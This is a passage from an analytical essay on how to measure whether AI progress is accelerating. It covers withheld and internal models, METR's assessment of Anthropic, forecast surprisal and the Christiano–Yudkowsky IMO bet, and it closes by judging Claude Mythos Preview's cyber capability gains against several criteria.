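If the rate stays at 10 points a year, the second jump would be 0.8 years, and the two jumps would add up to the original 1.5. Withholding the model doesn't change the developer's progress by 2026. But anyone who counts only jumps of a year or more would find one in the public record and none once the withheld model is included.

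### Frequent releases and Epoch AI's four data sets

Progress can also seem to speed up because a company releases models more often. Suppose a developer's best model improves steadily by 12 points a year. The developer releases its best model once a year for two years and then every two months. Between releases, the public keeps using the old model:

| Year | Releases | Developer's best score, yearly average | Best public score, yearly average |
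|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 18 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 30 | 29 |

The public average rises by 12 points one year and 17 the next, although the developer's rate of improvement stays the same. The extra 5 points are a one-time gain, because the public model now trails the developer's best by an average of 1 point instead of 6. If the developer keeps to the new schedule, the public average goes back to rising by 12 points a year.

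When Epoch AI compared growth curves in April 2026, it guarded against this by preparing each set of scores in four ways. The last column below shows each method applied to mid-2025 in the worked example, without the withheld model.

| Data set | What it contains | Score for mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Records on release | Each model that beat all earlier ones, on its release date | None |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | None |
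| Daily maximum | The best score available on each day | 120 |
| Daily interpolation | A value for each day on a straight line between successive records | 132.5 |

In the first two data sets, periods with many releases influence the fitted curve more. The daily sets give every day equal weight, but the daily maximum still shows the false acceleration from the example above. Interpolation removes it because the straight lines between releases follow the developer's steady progress exactly. Epoch AI's main conclusions held in all four data sets, so more frequent releases probably don't explain the acceleration it found.

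Interpolation can also mislead, because it assumes smooth progress. In the worked example, its estimate is within half a point of the withheld model's score. But if the developer had made no progress until December 2025 and then gained 25 points in a week, interpolation would still give 132.5 for mid-2025 and hide a real jump. It also needs the next record to fill in the days before it, so it can't be used for the most recent months.

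It also doesn't correct for luck. Every score contains some error, and the more models companies release, the more likely one is to set a record by luck. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the higher score from two equally capable models will be about 1 point too high on average, and the highest from ten will be about 3 points too high.

### Training, internal use, announcement and release

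A developer finishes training a model, gives its own staff access, announces it and then releases it. Months can pass between the end of training and the release. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* charts code written per engineer and marks Claude Mythos Preview twice, once when staff got access and again when the company announced it. The right date depends on the question. The end of training is best for judging what a company's methods could achieve, and the start of internal use is best for judging whether a model sped up the company's research. The release date matters most to customers.

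If every model waited equally long for release, the choice of date would shift the whole record sideways without changing its slope. Changes in the wait do affect the slope:

measured rate = true rate × time between training dates ÷ time between release dates.

Suppose a developer finishes two models a year apart, and the second scores 12 points higher. If the developer holds the first for six months and the second for two, the releases are eight months apart and progress seems to be 18 points a year. If the developer held the second for a year instead, perhaps for longer safety tests, the apparent rate would be 8 points a year.

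Analysts can make the same error by dating older models by release and the newest ones by internal use. Only the older dates then include the wait between internal use and release, so the measured trend steepens at the end of the record. Any study that adds unreleased models to a public record faces this problem.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, used far more inside information than outsiders normally get. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which METR says it also reviewed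 data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model.

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this access did not let METR freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR therefore probably relied heavily on scores that Anthropic had measured. Shortly before, METR (2026) had evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in much the same way ahead of its release. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own.

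The central measurement is the growth of the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. METR estimated that the index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After a year at 1.9 times the old rate, a company is 0.9 years ahead of its earlier trend.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. With other methods, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, a lead of about a month to nearly two years. Including all developers' models gave 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

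METR's overall judgement that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed rests partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that it had done so. Anthropic said the redacted material, which includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, might help other developers move faster. Publishing it might not settle the question, since METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

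Bot Mutiny's summary also includes details relevant to METR's independence. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

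An earlier case shows how much editing a report can change a reader's impression. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August described a large speed-up from AI, but one below a doubling. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below a factor of two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold in the company's safety policy. The public statement was defensible, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close the estimate was to a doubling.

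### One step at Mythos or a steeper slope

dprkay, a pseudonymous LessWrong user who redrew METR's AECI chart, puts the current trend at about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the old rate, the old rate was about 15. Suppose Mythos Preview was a one-time step. Later models should then stay the same distance above the old line. If the slope changed instead, the distance should grow by about 14 points a year, or 1.2 points a month.

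Two months after Mythos Preview, the two accounts therefore differ by little more than 2 points. Versions of the same model can differ by almost as much. Two internal models in METR's chart share dates with public models and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, and dprkay takes each pair to be versions of the same pretrained model. With a gap this small, a short public record cannot show which account is right. Internal models help because they show where the company's next releases are heading, and each extra month of progress widens the gap between the two accounts by 1.2 points.

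Scores that Anthropic released in December make it possible to try this out. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's article on the release, gives Fable 5 an AECI of 169.9 in June and Fable 5.2, the best public model, 179.4. Fable 5 has the same pretraining loss as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. Suppose that Anthropic had already reached 169.9 in April. At the old rate, it would have reached

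169.9 + 15 × 7 ÷ 12 = 178.7

by November. Fable 5.2 is within a point of that, so a single step in April is enough to explain the public models. However, Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3, which is 7.6 points above the prediction.

Part of this excess comes from the delay before release. Commenters on LessWrong put Anthropic's public models two to three months behind its internal ones, and at the old rate scores rise by nearly 4 points in three months. Subtracting that leaves about half the excess, which favours a change of slope but is not overwhelming evidence for one. The public result also depends heavily on the start date. If the count starts in June, when Fable 5 came out, the old rate predicts only about 176 for November, and even Fable 5.2 is 3 points above that.

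Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model, one of its smaller models, had already put the acceleration at about 1.7. Data from newer internal models then raised the estimate to 1.9. On this account, the acceleration was already present without the internal data, but those data made it much harder to argue that it happened in a single step.

dprkay thinks both happened. A step at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits METR's chart quite well when Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models are left out. Waiting ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, so that its effect on research has time to show, gives a ratio of 1.69. This refit uses no data beyond the published chart, and a curve with a free step and a free slope will fit a few noisy points more easily than one with only a free slope. Still, a step is a reasonable guess for the first model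 of a new, larger class. The practical difference from METR's figure is modest. At an old rate of 15 points a year, a ratio of 1.63 means about 24 points a year, and a ratio of 1.9 means about 28.

The choice of model family also matters. dprkay found that the Opus models, taken alone, had been rising at 34.8 points a year, faster than the larger Mythos models. The two trends cannot both continue for long, because Opus would soon overtake Mythos. dprkay suggests that Opus was catching up by learning from Mythos's outputs, and that Anthropic's overall acceleration may have been about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently.

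### One company's break and the industry's

nostalgebraist argues that the industry did not speed up twice. OpenAI led the field after its acceleration in 2024, so that acceleration looked like the industry's, although Anthropic's models showed no change at the time. Anthropic then sped up in late 2025, caught up and took the lead. Each company roughly doubled its rate once, and the industry is not moving at four times its original rate.

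A hypothetical example shows why this can be hard to see in the frontier series. Suppose OpenAI's rate of progress rose from 7 to 14 points a year in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from 8 to 16 in late 2025. While Anthropic is behind, its faster progress does not affect the frontier. After it takes the lead, the frontier's rate rises from 14 to 16, or by 14%, although Anthropic's rate has doubled. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with this example, because OpenAI's earlier acceleration had already raised the baseline rate. In spring 2026, Todd had offered a related explanation for Mythos, that Anthropic had been lagging on the ECI and may just have caught up.

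nostalgebraist also doubts METR's view that AI assistance is the main cause. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's break in 2024, because they were not yet good enough. A similar break at Anthropic a year later might then be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving late.

The December figures are some evidence against this being the full explanation. OpenAI's AECI rose from 149 with o3 to 176.4 with GPT-6.2 Astra, released nineteen months later, which is about 17 points a year. Anthropic's current rate is about 29 points a year, much higher than one would expect if it had only adopted the same technique. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but tested OpenAI's models as the public gets them. However, a constant advantage would raise Claude's scores without making them grow faster.

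Anthropic had also begun to benefit from reinforcement learning well before late 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored 7.6 points higher than its predecessor with almost the same pretraining loss. That loss, which reinforcement learning after pretraining cannot affect, then fell from 0.279 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.250 in Mythos Preview and 0.237 in Fable 5.2. Late adoption of reinforcement learning may explain the start of Anthropic's acceleration, but better base models also contributed. METR partly agrees about the start, since it thinks causes other than AI assistance probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It guesses that AI assistance now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

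The industry frontier is the better series for estimating how soon the world will face more capable models. A single company's trend is more informative about the effect of AI on research, because a change in which company leads the industry cannot produce a break in it.

### How much AI would have to help

Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure, but outsiders can work out what it would require. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, does this without having seen the redacted report, although she works at METR. Suppose that better algorithms and more physical computing power each supplied half of the earlier growth in effective compute. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate. If algorithms supplied two-thirds of the earlier growth, they have to improve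 two and a half times as fast.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so speeding up their work does not speed up discovery by the same factor. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments).

With a fixed amount of compute, tripling the rate of progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates a range of four to nine times, because some of the acceleration may have other causes. She raises her guess to about ten for the present, because researchers use up the easiest ideas first. Anthropic staff informally estimate that internal models speed them up about twelvefold. The rough agreement between these estimates is encouraging but weak evidence, because one comes from a simple model and the other from people's impressions of their own productivity.

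*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) objects that OpenAI should then show a large acceleration too, since its models are not far behind Anthropic's. In OpenAI's own data, researchers use about ten times as many tokens as in July and write far more code, but the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off. This is a fair challenge to any claim based on tokens or lines of code, but it is less damaging to Cotra's calculation, in which the compute for experiments is fixed and researchers can gain by choosing and designing experiments better. A doubling at Anthropic without a comparable effect at OpenAI would still need explaining.

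### The gap in December 2026

On 4 December, Anthropic published scores for three internal models along with its loss curve. The table sets them beside the best public Claude model of the same month, using 机器之心's figures:

| Month in 2026 | Best public Claude model | Its AECI | Internal model's AECI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1 | 174.6 | 175.8 | 1.2 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | 177.4 | 181.8 | 4.4 |
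| November | Fable 5.2 | 179.4 | 186.3 | 6.9 |

From August to November, Anthropic's public score rose by 4.8 points and its internal score by 10.5. Three months is too short to estimate a reliable rate, but a chart of public models would show less than half of Anthropic's progress over that period.

The latest gap equals about three months of progress at 29 points a year, or five and a half months at the old rate of 15 points. Anthropic's internal record gives another estimate that does not depend on the scale. Its internal models passed Fable 5.2's score between August and September, so the public in early December was about three months behind what Anthropic had reached internally.

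Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, noted that the gap is about as large as the step from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. A commenter replied that this was on trend, because the same pace would have taken an Opus model to 185 by mid-November. Both are right, since the internal model would be a large jump over anything the public has used, but it continues Anthropic's recent pace.

AECI values from different documents are not always comparable. Another commenter noted that Anthropic's system card gives Mythos 5.2 a score of 177.12, more than 2 points below Fable 5.2's score in the December charts, perhaps because Anthropic had changed the weighting. Earlier, Anthropic had published the values only as a plot, and *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* describes reading each value off the plot.

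OpenAI's internal model from November has no public AECI score, so nobody outside the companies can plot an industry frontier that includes unreleased models.

### What regular disclosure would add

Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response to OpenAI's, and neither company is obliged to publish more. Voluntary disclosures are hard to use for measuring trends because a company may publish when it has impressive results or stay silent during a slow period. The gaps would distort the record much as irregular releases do.

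Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking three kinds of information inside AI companies: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. The first and third would help identify the causes of an acceleration. None of them measures the capability of unreleased models, so they could not show whether an acceleration had happened.

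A short quarterly table would fill that gap. On a fixed date, each company could report the score of its best model, released or not, along with the dates when training ended and staff first got access. It would also need to state the harness and inference budget and use the same version of the index throughout. In the worked example, outsiders would have learned about the score of 132 in the summer of 2025. At Anthropic's estimated rates, the scores expected from a single step and from a lasting change of slope would differ by about 7 points after two quarters.

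Companies have less reason to keep such a table confidential than to keep what METR saw confidential, because a score does little to help competitors reproduce the method behind it. Outsiders would still need assurance that the reported model was the company's best. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting outside evaluators with access similar to their own staff's, and Kaplan wants these evaluators to test unreleased models directly. The evaluators could confirm the scores and dates without publishing anything about how the companies trained the models.

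## Surprise measured against forecasts

The third baseline is what people expected. A new release often surprises people outside an AI company more than it surprises the company's staff, because outsiders can't see unreleased models. To use this baseline, an analyst needs a forecast recorded before the result, preferably with probabilities. There are three common ways to measure how far the result departed from the forecast.

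The percentile is the share of the forecaster's probability that lay below the actual score. The standardised error is the distance from the median forecast in standard deviations:

standardised error = (score − median forecast) ÷ standard deviation.

Surprisal is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the probability. An event given a 50% chance has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one given a one-in-eight chance has 3 bits.

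In the worked example, the median forecast for 2026 was 132 with a standard deviation of 6.5, and the model scored 145:

(145 − 132) ÷ 6.5 = 2.

If the forecast follows a normal distribution, the chance of a score at least this high is 2.3%, which puts the score at about the 98th percentile, with a surprisal of about 5.5 bits. These forecasters should have been quite surprised by the jump, although AI Impacts would not list it.

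### Vague and overconfident forecasts

The result depends heavily on how sure the forecasters were. Suppose four of them had the same median of 132 but different standard deviations:

| Standard deviation | Standardised error | Chance of 145 or more | Surprisal of exactly 145 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.25 | 4 | 0.003% | 14.5 bits |
| 6.5 | 2 | 2.3% | 6.9 bits |
| 13 | 1 | 16% | 5.7 bits |
| 26 | 0.5 | 31% | 6.2 bits |

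The most confident and the vaguest forecasters named the same middle value, but the result was extremely unlikely under the first forecast and unremarkable under the second. A forecaster can therefore avoid surprise by being vague enough. The surprisal in the last column, which uses scores rounded to whole points, penalises both overconfidence and vagueness. It falls until the standard deviation reaches 13, then rises because a forecaster who spreads probability over a huge range gives little of it to any one score. Total surprisal over many questions is therefore a fair way to compare forecasters.

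A calibration record shows whether a forecaster's stated confidence is justified. For a well-calibrated forecaster, events given a 2% chance happen about 2% of the time. Suppose that on past questions the standardised errors of the forecasters in the worked example had a standard deviation of 1.6 instead of 1. Their forecasts were too narrow, so the corrected error for the 2026 model is 2 ÷ 1.6 = 1.25, which gives a chance of about 11% instead of 2.3%. With only twenty past questions, the figure of 1.6 would be uncertain by about a sixth, and by more if one development, such as the arrival of reasoning models, had caused many of the errors.

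A forecast made only in words cannot be corrected this way. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had to turn this forecast into something testable before he could explain why he doubted it. Without a test and a probability, two people could look at the same model and disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

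### Surprise and deviation from trend

A result can surprise people without departing from its trend, and it can depart from its trend without surprising them. All four combinations have occurred:

| Case | Compared with a trend | Compared with expectations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's final pretraining loss | On the compute-scaled trend | OpenAI had predicted it |
| Time horizons in early 2026 | Close to the trend since 2024 | Longer than a leading forecaster expected |
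| Anthropic's progress in the year to October 2026 | About twice the earlier rate | Company insiders had expected it |
| The o3 preview on ARC-AGI | About six years ahead, counting from o1 | ARC Prize called it surprising |

In the second case, Ajeya Cotra published her forecasts on 14 January 2026, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. The long-run trend implied just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra thought the recent trend might be faster, so she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Three weeks later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and she wrote that her forecast already seemed much too conservative.

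METR had already suggested a faster trend for 2024, with the horizon doubling about every four months. That trend would have put the horizon at about 48 hours by the end of 2026, above Cotra's 80th percentile. It would have put the February figure at about 7 hours, within METR's 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR enlarged its task set in January, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. But Opus 4.6 was about six months early against the long-run trend, so whether this case counts as on trend depends on the trend's start date.

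In February Cotra guessed that the true time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, whether or not METR could measure it. If her January forecast is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, it gave a horizon that long only about a 1% chance. It seems more likely that the January forecast was too narrow than that the February model was extraordinary news. Her January forecast for the ECI has held up much better. She expected 169, and Epoch AI's September trend line reaches 170 at the turn of the year. It may never be possible to score the time horizon forecast properly, because METR's measurements became unreliable above 16 hours.

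The third case surprised outsiders but not insiders. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR later estimated a speed-up of about 2 times for Anthropic, with a range of 1.3 to 3, so the two ranges meet only at 1.3. If AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.8. That gain over the normal rate is roughly three to five times what Greenblatt expected.

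The surprisal of that result cannot be calculated because the reported range has no probability attached. It was probably a range of best guesses. Greenblatt is very unlikely to have meant it as an 80% interval on a bell curve, since a factor of 2 would then be about ten standard deviations above his median, even on a logarithmic scale.

Greenblatt had also said in advance what would change his mind. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he said he would radically shorten his timelines, his estimates of when very powerful AI will arrive, if he came to believe that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its employees do everything four times as fast. He called this very unlikely. His judgement may have been correct when he made it in the spring, but if METR is right, his condition has probably been met since, because Cotra's range for the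 labour speed-up behind a doubling starts at four. By then he had already raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's estimate surprised so many people, including METR's own staff. Employees of AI companies had been saying publicly that progress was very fast, and six weeks earlier the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

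### Naming a trend before the event

People can easily say afterwards that a result was on trend. In a written debate with Yudkowsky in September 2021, Christiano argued that AlphaGo was not a big departure from the trend. Go programs had improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year since 1980. The first AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, and extra computing power explained about one of those stones.

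Yudkowsky suspected that someone had looked back and picked a unit that made progress look regular. Christiano answered that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. But he found a much larger departure for AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero. It was about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012, and the earlier rate was about 200 points a year:

3,200 ÷ 200 − 5 = 11 years ahead.

He lowered his estimate to account for hardware and for ratings inflated by programs playing against themselves, and settled on about ten years. A jump of that size roughly meets AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity.

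Later, Yudkowsky said that people can always tell a story that makes past events look normal and predictable, but he didn't remember the AI field announcing, a year before AlphaGo, that it was about to beat the best professionals. Christiano thought that an earlier paper on neural networks for Go had made the result easy to foresee. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano had said at the time that AlphaGo would win because it was on trend, and Christiano offered to search his old comments. The paper supports a reasonable argument about what was knowable, but it is weaker evidence than a dated prediction.

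Christiano had the same complaint about Yudkowsky, who said that events kept surprising gradualists. Christiano argued that Yudkowsky could claim credit for this only if he said beforehand what he expected. Yudkowsky found this hard because he thought most of the future was unpredictable.

A few striking events don't settle such an argument, because surprisal also counts the years without a jump. Suppose one person gives a 5% chance each year to a large jump in some field, and another gives 20%. If one jump occurs in ten years, the first person's total surprisal is 5.0 bits and the second's is 5.2. The first person does slightly better because the second accumulates more surprisal in each of the nine years without a jump. With two jumps, the totals are 9.2 and 7.2 bits, and the second person does clearly better. Counting only the jumps would favor the second person in both cases.

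### The bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad

Later that year the two men found a question they disagreed on. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for secondary-school students, with six difficult problems over two days. Christiano (2022) set out the terms of their bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that, at some IMO from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal under the contestants' time limits. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

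They staked credibility instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain

log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit.

If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. One bit means that an observer who had trusted both equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano soon withdrew that advice because neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

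In July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-medal performance on the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes one of the company's researchers, who said the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, had no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. A prediction market on the question later resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

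Yudkowsky won, but he had also thought the event unlikely. The result is also weak evidence about whether progress is smooth. Christiano had noted beforehand that there was almost no trend to extrapolate and that few people had been working on automated theorem proving. Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal standard in 2024, so gold the following year was not a large jump, although it had seemed improbable in 2022. Christiano had nevertheless said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard, or sudden, takeoff from 30% to 50%. The bet was useful in that it made him commit to a change of mind before he knew the result.

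### Whose forecast, and from what date

The Olympiad result had a very different surprisal for different people, on nearly the same question:

| Forecast | Probability of gold | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2022 | 8% | 3.6 bits |
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | 16% | 2.6 bits |
| A commenter on the bet | 30% | 1.7 bits |
| Play-money market, early price | 40% | 1.3 bits |
| Same market after OpenAI's announcement | 93% | 0.1 bits |

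The early market price was unreliable because one trader had just moved it down from 58%. People can still call the result shocking by citing Christiano or expected by citing the market.

The public rarely records forecasts that can be compared with later developments. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) told general readers that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Few of those readers probably had an earlier estimate to compare this with. Public surprise at AI news therefore often means only that many people are talking about it.

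Domain experts know how hard a task is but may know little about how fast AI is improving. Forecasts made before AlphaGo's success in Go suggest this, since they put that success another decade away. Practised forecasters have scored track records, but they can still miss badly. A comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* notes that scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose far faster in one year than Hypermind's forecasters had predicted.

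Developers have the best information. In the worked example, a forecaster who knew that the 2026 model would use a hundred times as much compute could have predicted 140. With the same standard deviation, that forecast gives a 22% chance of a score of 145 or more. But developers also have commercial reasons to raise or lower expectations, and their staff's impressions may not be calibrated. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. The survey had problems with its sample and wording, and METR's earlier research had found it difficult to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

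The date of a forecast matters as much as who made it, because news arrives in stages. Suppose an outsider in January gives a 3% chance that Anthropic's progress will double in speed, raises it to 30% after reading a system card in September, and learns in November that it has doubled. The November report has a surprisal of 1.7 bits measured against the September forecast, but 5.1 bits against the January one. A company that releases hints gradually can therefore make a large jump look unsurprising on the day of the announcement. The January forecast is the right one for judging how well people foresaw the year's progress.

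### Whether surprise is a good criterion

The best argument for using surprise is that people prepare for what they expect. Suppose a government knows that a dangerous capability is two years away at the old rate of progress, and it expects AI to speed progress up by a factor of 1.2. It plans for 20 months. If the real factor is 2, it has only 12 months, eight fewer than it planned for. That shortfall is just as serious if an analyst later finds a curve that passes through every point. Forecasts also work where there is no trend to extend, as with the Olympiad, and they can use anything the forecaster knows.

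Forecasters can also record what they think an acceleration would lead to. In a pilot study, METR (2025) asked how a tripling of the pace of AI progress would affect global energy consumption and the risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19. If the pace does triple, those answers will help show which consequences people had foreseen.

The main argument against using surprise as a test is that it depends on the observer as well as the technology. Forecasters learn, so a second jump of the same size will surprise them less, even though it gives the world no more time to adapt. People can also expect an event without preparing for it. Anthropic's insiders saw the acceleration coming, but that did little to help an outside regulator who didn't believe them.

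Surprise is a reasonable measure of whether a group was likely to be ready, provided that the group recorded its probabilities early and has a known record of accuracy. It is weak evidence that the technology itself jumped, because a poor forecast can make regular progress look like a break. To test for a jump, an analyst still has to compare the result with the prior rate of progress and the compute-scaled trend.

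## Claude Mythos Preview judged by each criterion

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model, with up to $100 million in free use, to repair weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic called the model's security skills a leap. Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, judged it only incrementally better than other recent models. The security researcher Schneier, in *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, also doubted that it was a step change.

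### Seven months ahead on a security index

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding weaknesses in software from exploiting known ones. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploitation of known weaknesses, into an index built like the ECI. Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the straight line that models had followed since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

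*How good is Mythos?*, a May analysis in the newsletter Point Estimate, had estimated that Mythos Preview was only 0.75 months ahead on security tests and GPT-5.5 was 1.36 months ahead. Its results are compatible with Epoch AI's for GPT-5.5 but not for Mythos Preview, because its 90th percentile for Mythos Preview, 2.6 months, is below the lower bound of Epoch AI's interval.

Part of the difference arises because evaluators tested two versions of the model. Some had received an early checkpoint, a copy saved before Anthropic finished the model, and its security skills were very close to those of GPT-5.5. The version that Glasswing partners received in April was much stronger. People who said the two companies' models were equal were often right about the version they had seen.

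The other cause was that several benchmarks were close to their maximum. On CyberGym, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, and Point Estimate considered this the best evidence against a large jump. But some of CyberGym's tasks are too vaguely described to solve reliably. Epoch AI therefore set the maximum at 95% and suspected that the true limit was lower still. With a maximum of 95%, the odds of success, measured against what is achievable, are

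83.1 ÷ (95 − 83.1) = 7.0 for Mythos Preview and 81.8 ÷ (95 − 81.8) = 6.2 for GPT-5.5,

a difference of 13%. If the maximum were 85%, the odds would be 44 and 26, a difference of 71%. The same gap of 1.3 points can therefore mean almost nothing or a good deal.

Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, argued that progress was solid but incremental because Opus 4.6 had scored 66.6% on the same benchmark. Anthropic later revised that score to 74%, which makes the improvement look smaller. But a benchmark this close to its limit is a poor test of how large the improvement was.

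The gap was clearer on newer benchmarks, where scores were further from the maximum. On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete operations, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs and Claude Opus 4.8, a later model from a smaller class, in 16.6%. In a comparison that Wiblin cites in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits for one version of Firefox and Mythos Preview produced 181. Epoch AI's larger estimate is therefore the better one for the model Anthropic announced, at least for exploiting known weaknesses.

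The seven-month lead also depends on how the model is dated. Epoch AI dated Mythos Preview by its announcement, while most models in such trends are dated by their public release. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in early June, and counting from then would shorten the lead to about five months. In its current form, with 34 added security benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* can detect one-off jumps, but because of how it is scaled, it cannot show whether security skills have improved faster than other skills over the years.

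The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the best models' 80% time horizon on security tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the tests were too easy to measure how far above the trend it was. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

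### Anthropic's trend and the industry's

In the system card, the technical report published with the model, Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models on the AECI. It fitted two connected lines to the scores and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of the three preceding models marked the point where the lines met.

Much of that range could come from a single step with no lasting change in slope. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above an old trend of 13.6 points a year. It announced Mythos Preview about two months after Opus 4.6, and over two months the old trend adds 2.3 points. The apparent ratio is then

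(2.3 + 5.8) ÷ 2.3 = 3.5.

If the bend is instead at Opus 4.5, the same 5.8 points are spread over more than four months, and the ratio falls to about 2.2. Anthropic's own ratios also fall, from 4.3 with the bend at Opus 4.6 to 1.86 with it at Opus 4.5. Anthropic said it did not know whether later models would continue the steeper trend. Its later internal models suggest the change of slope is lasting, but nobody could have known that from the April data.

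Mythos Preview's AECI score was also uncertain. Most of the benchmarks behind the index were too easy for the model, and Anthropic warned that another reasonable selection of benchmarks could raise or lower the score. To check whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out, Anthropic refitted the index at each earlier release date with only the data available then.

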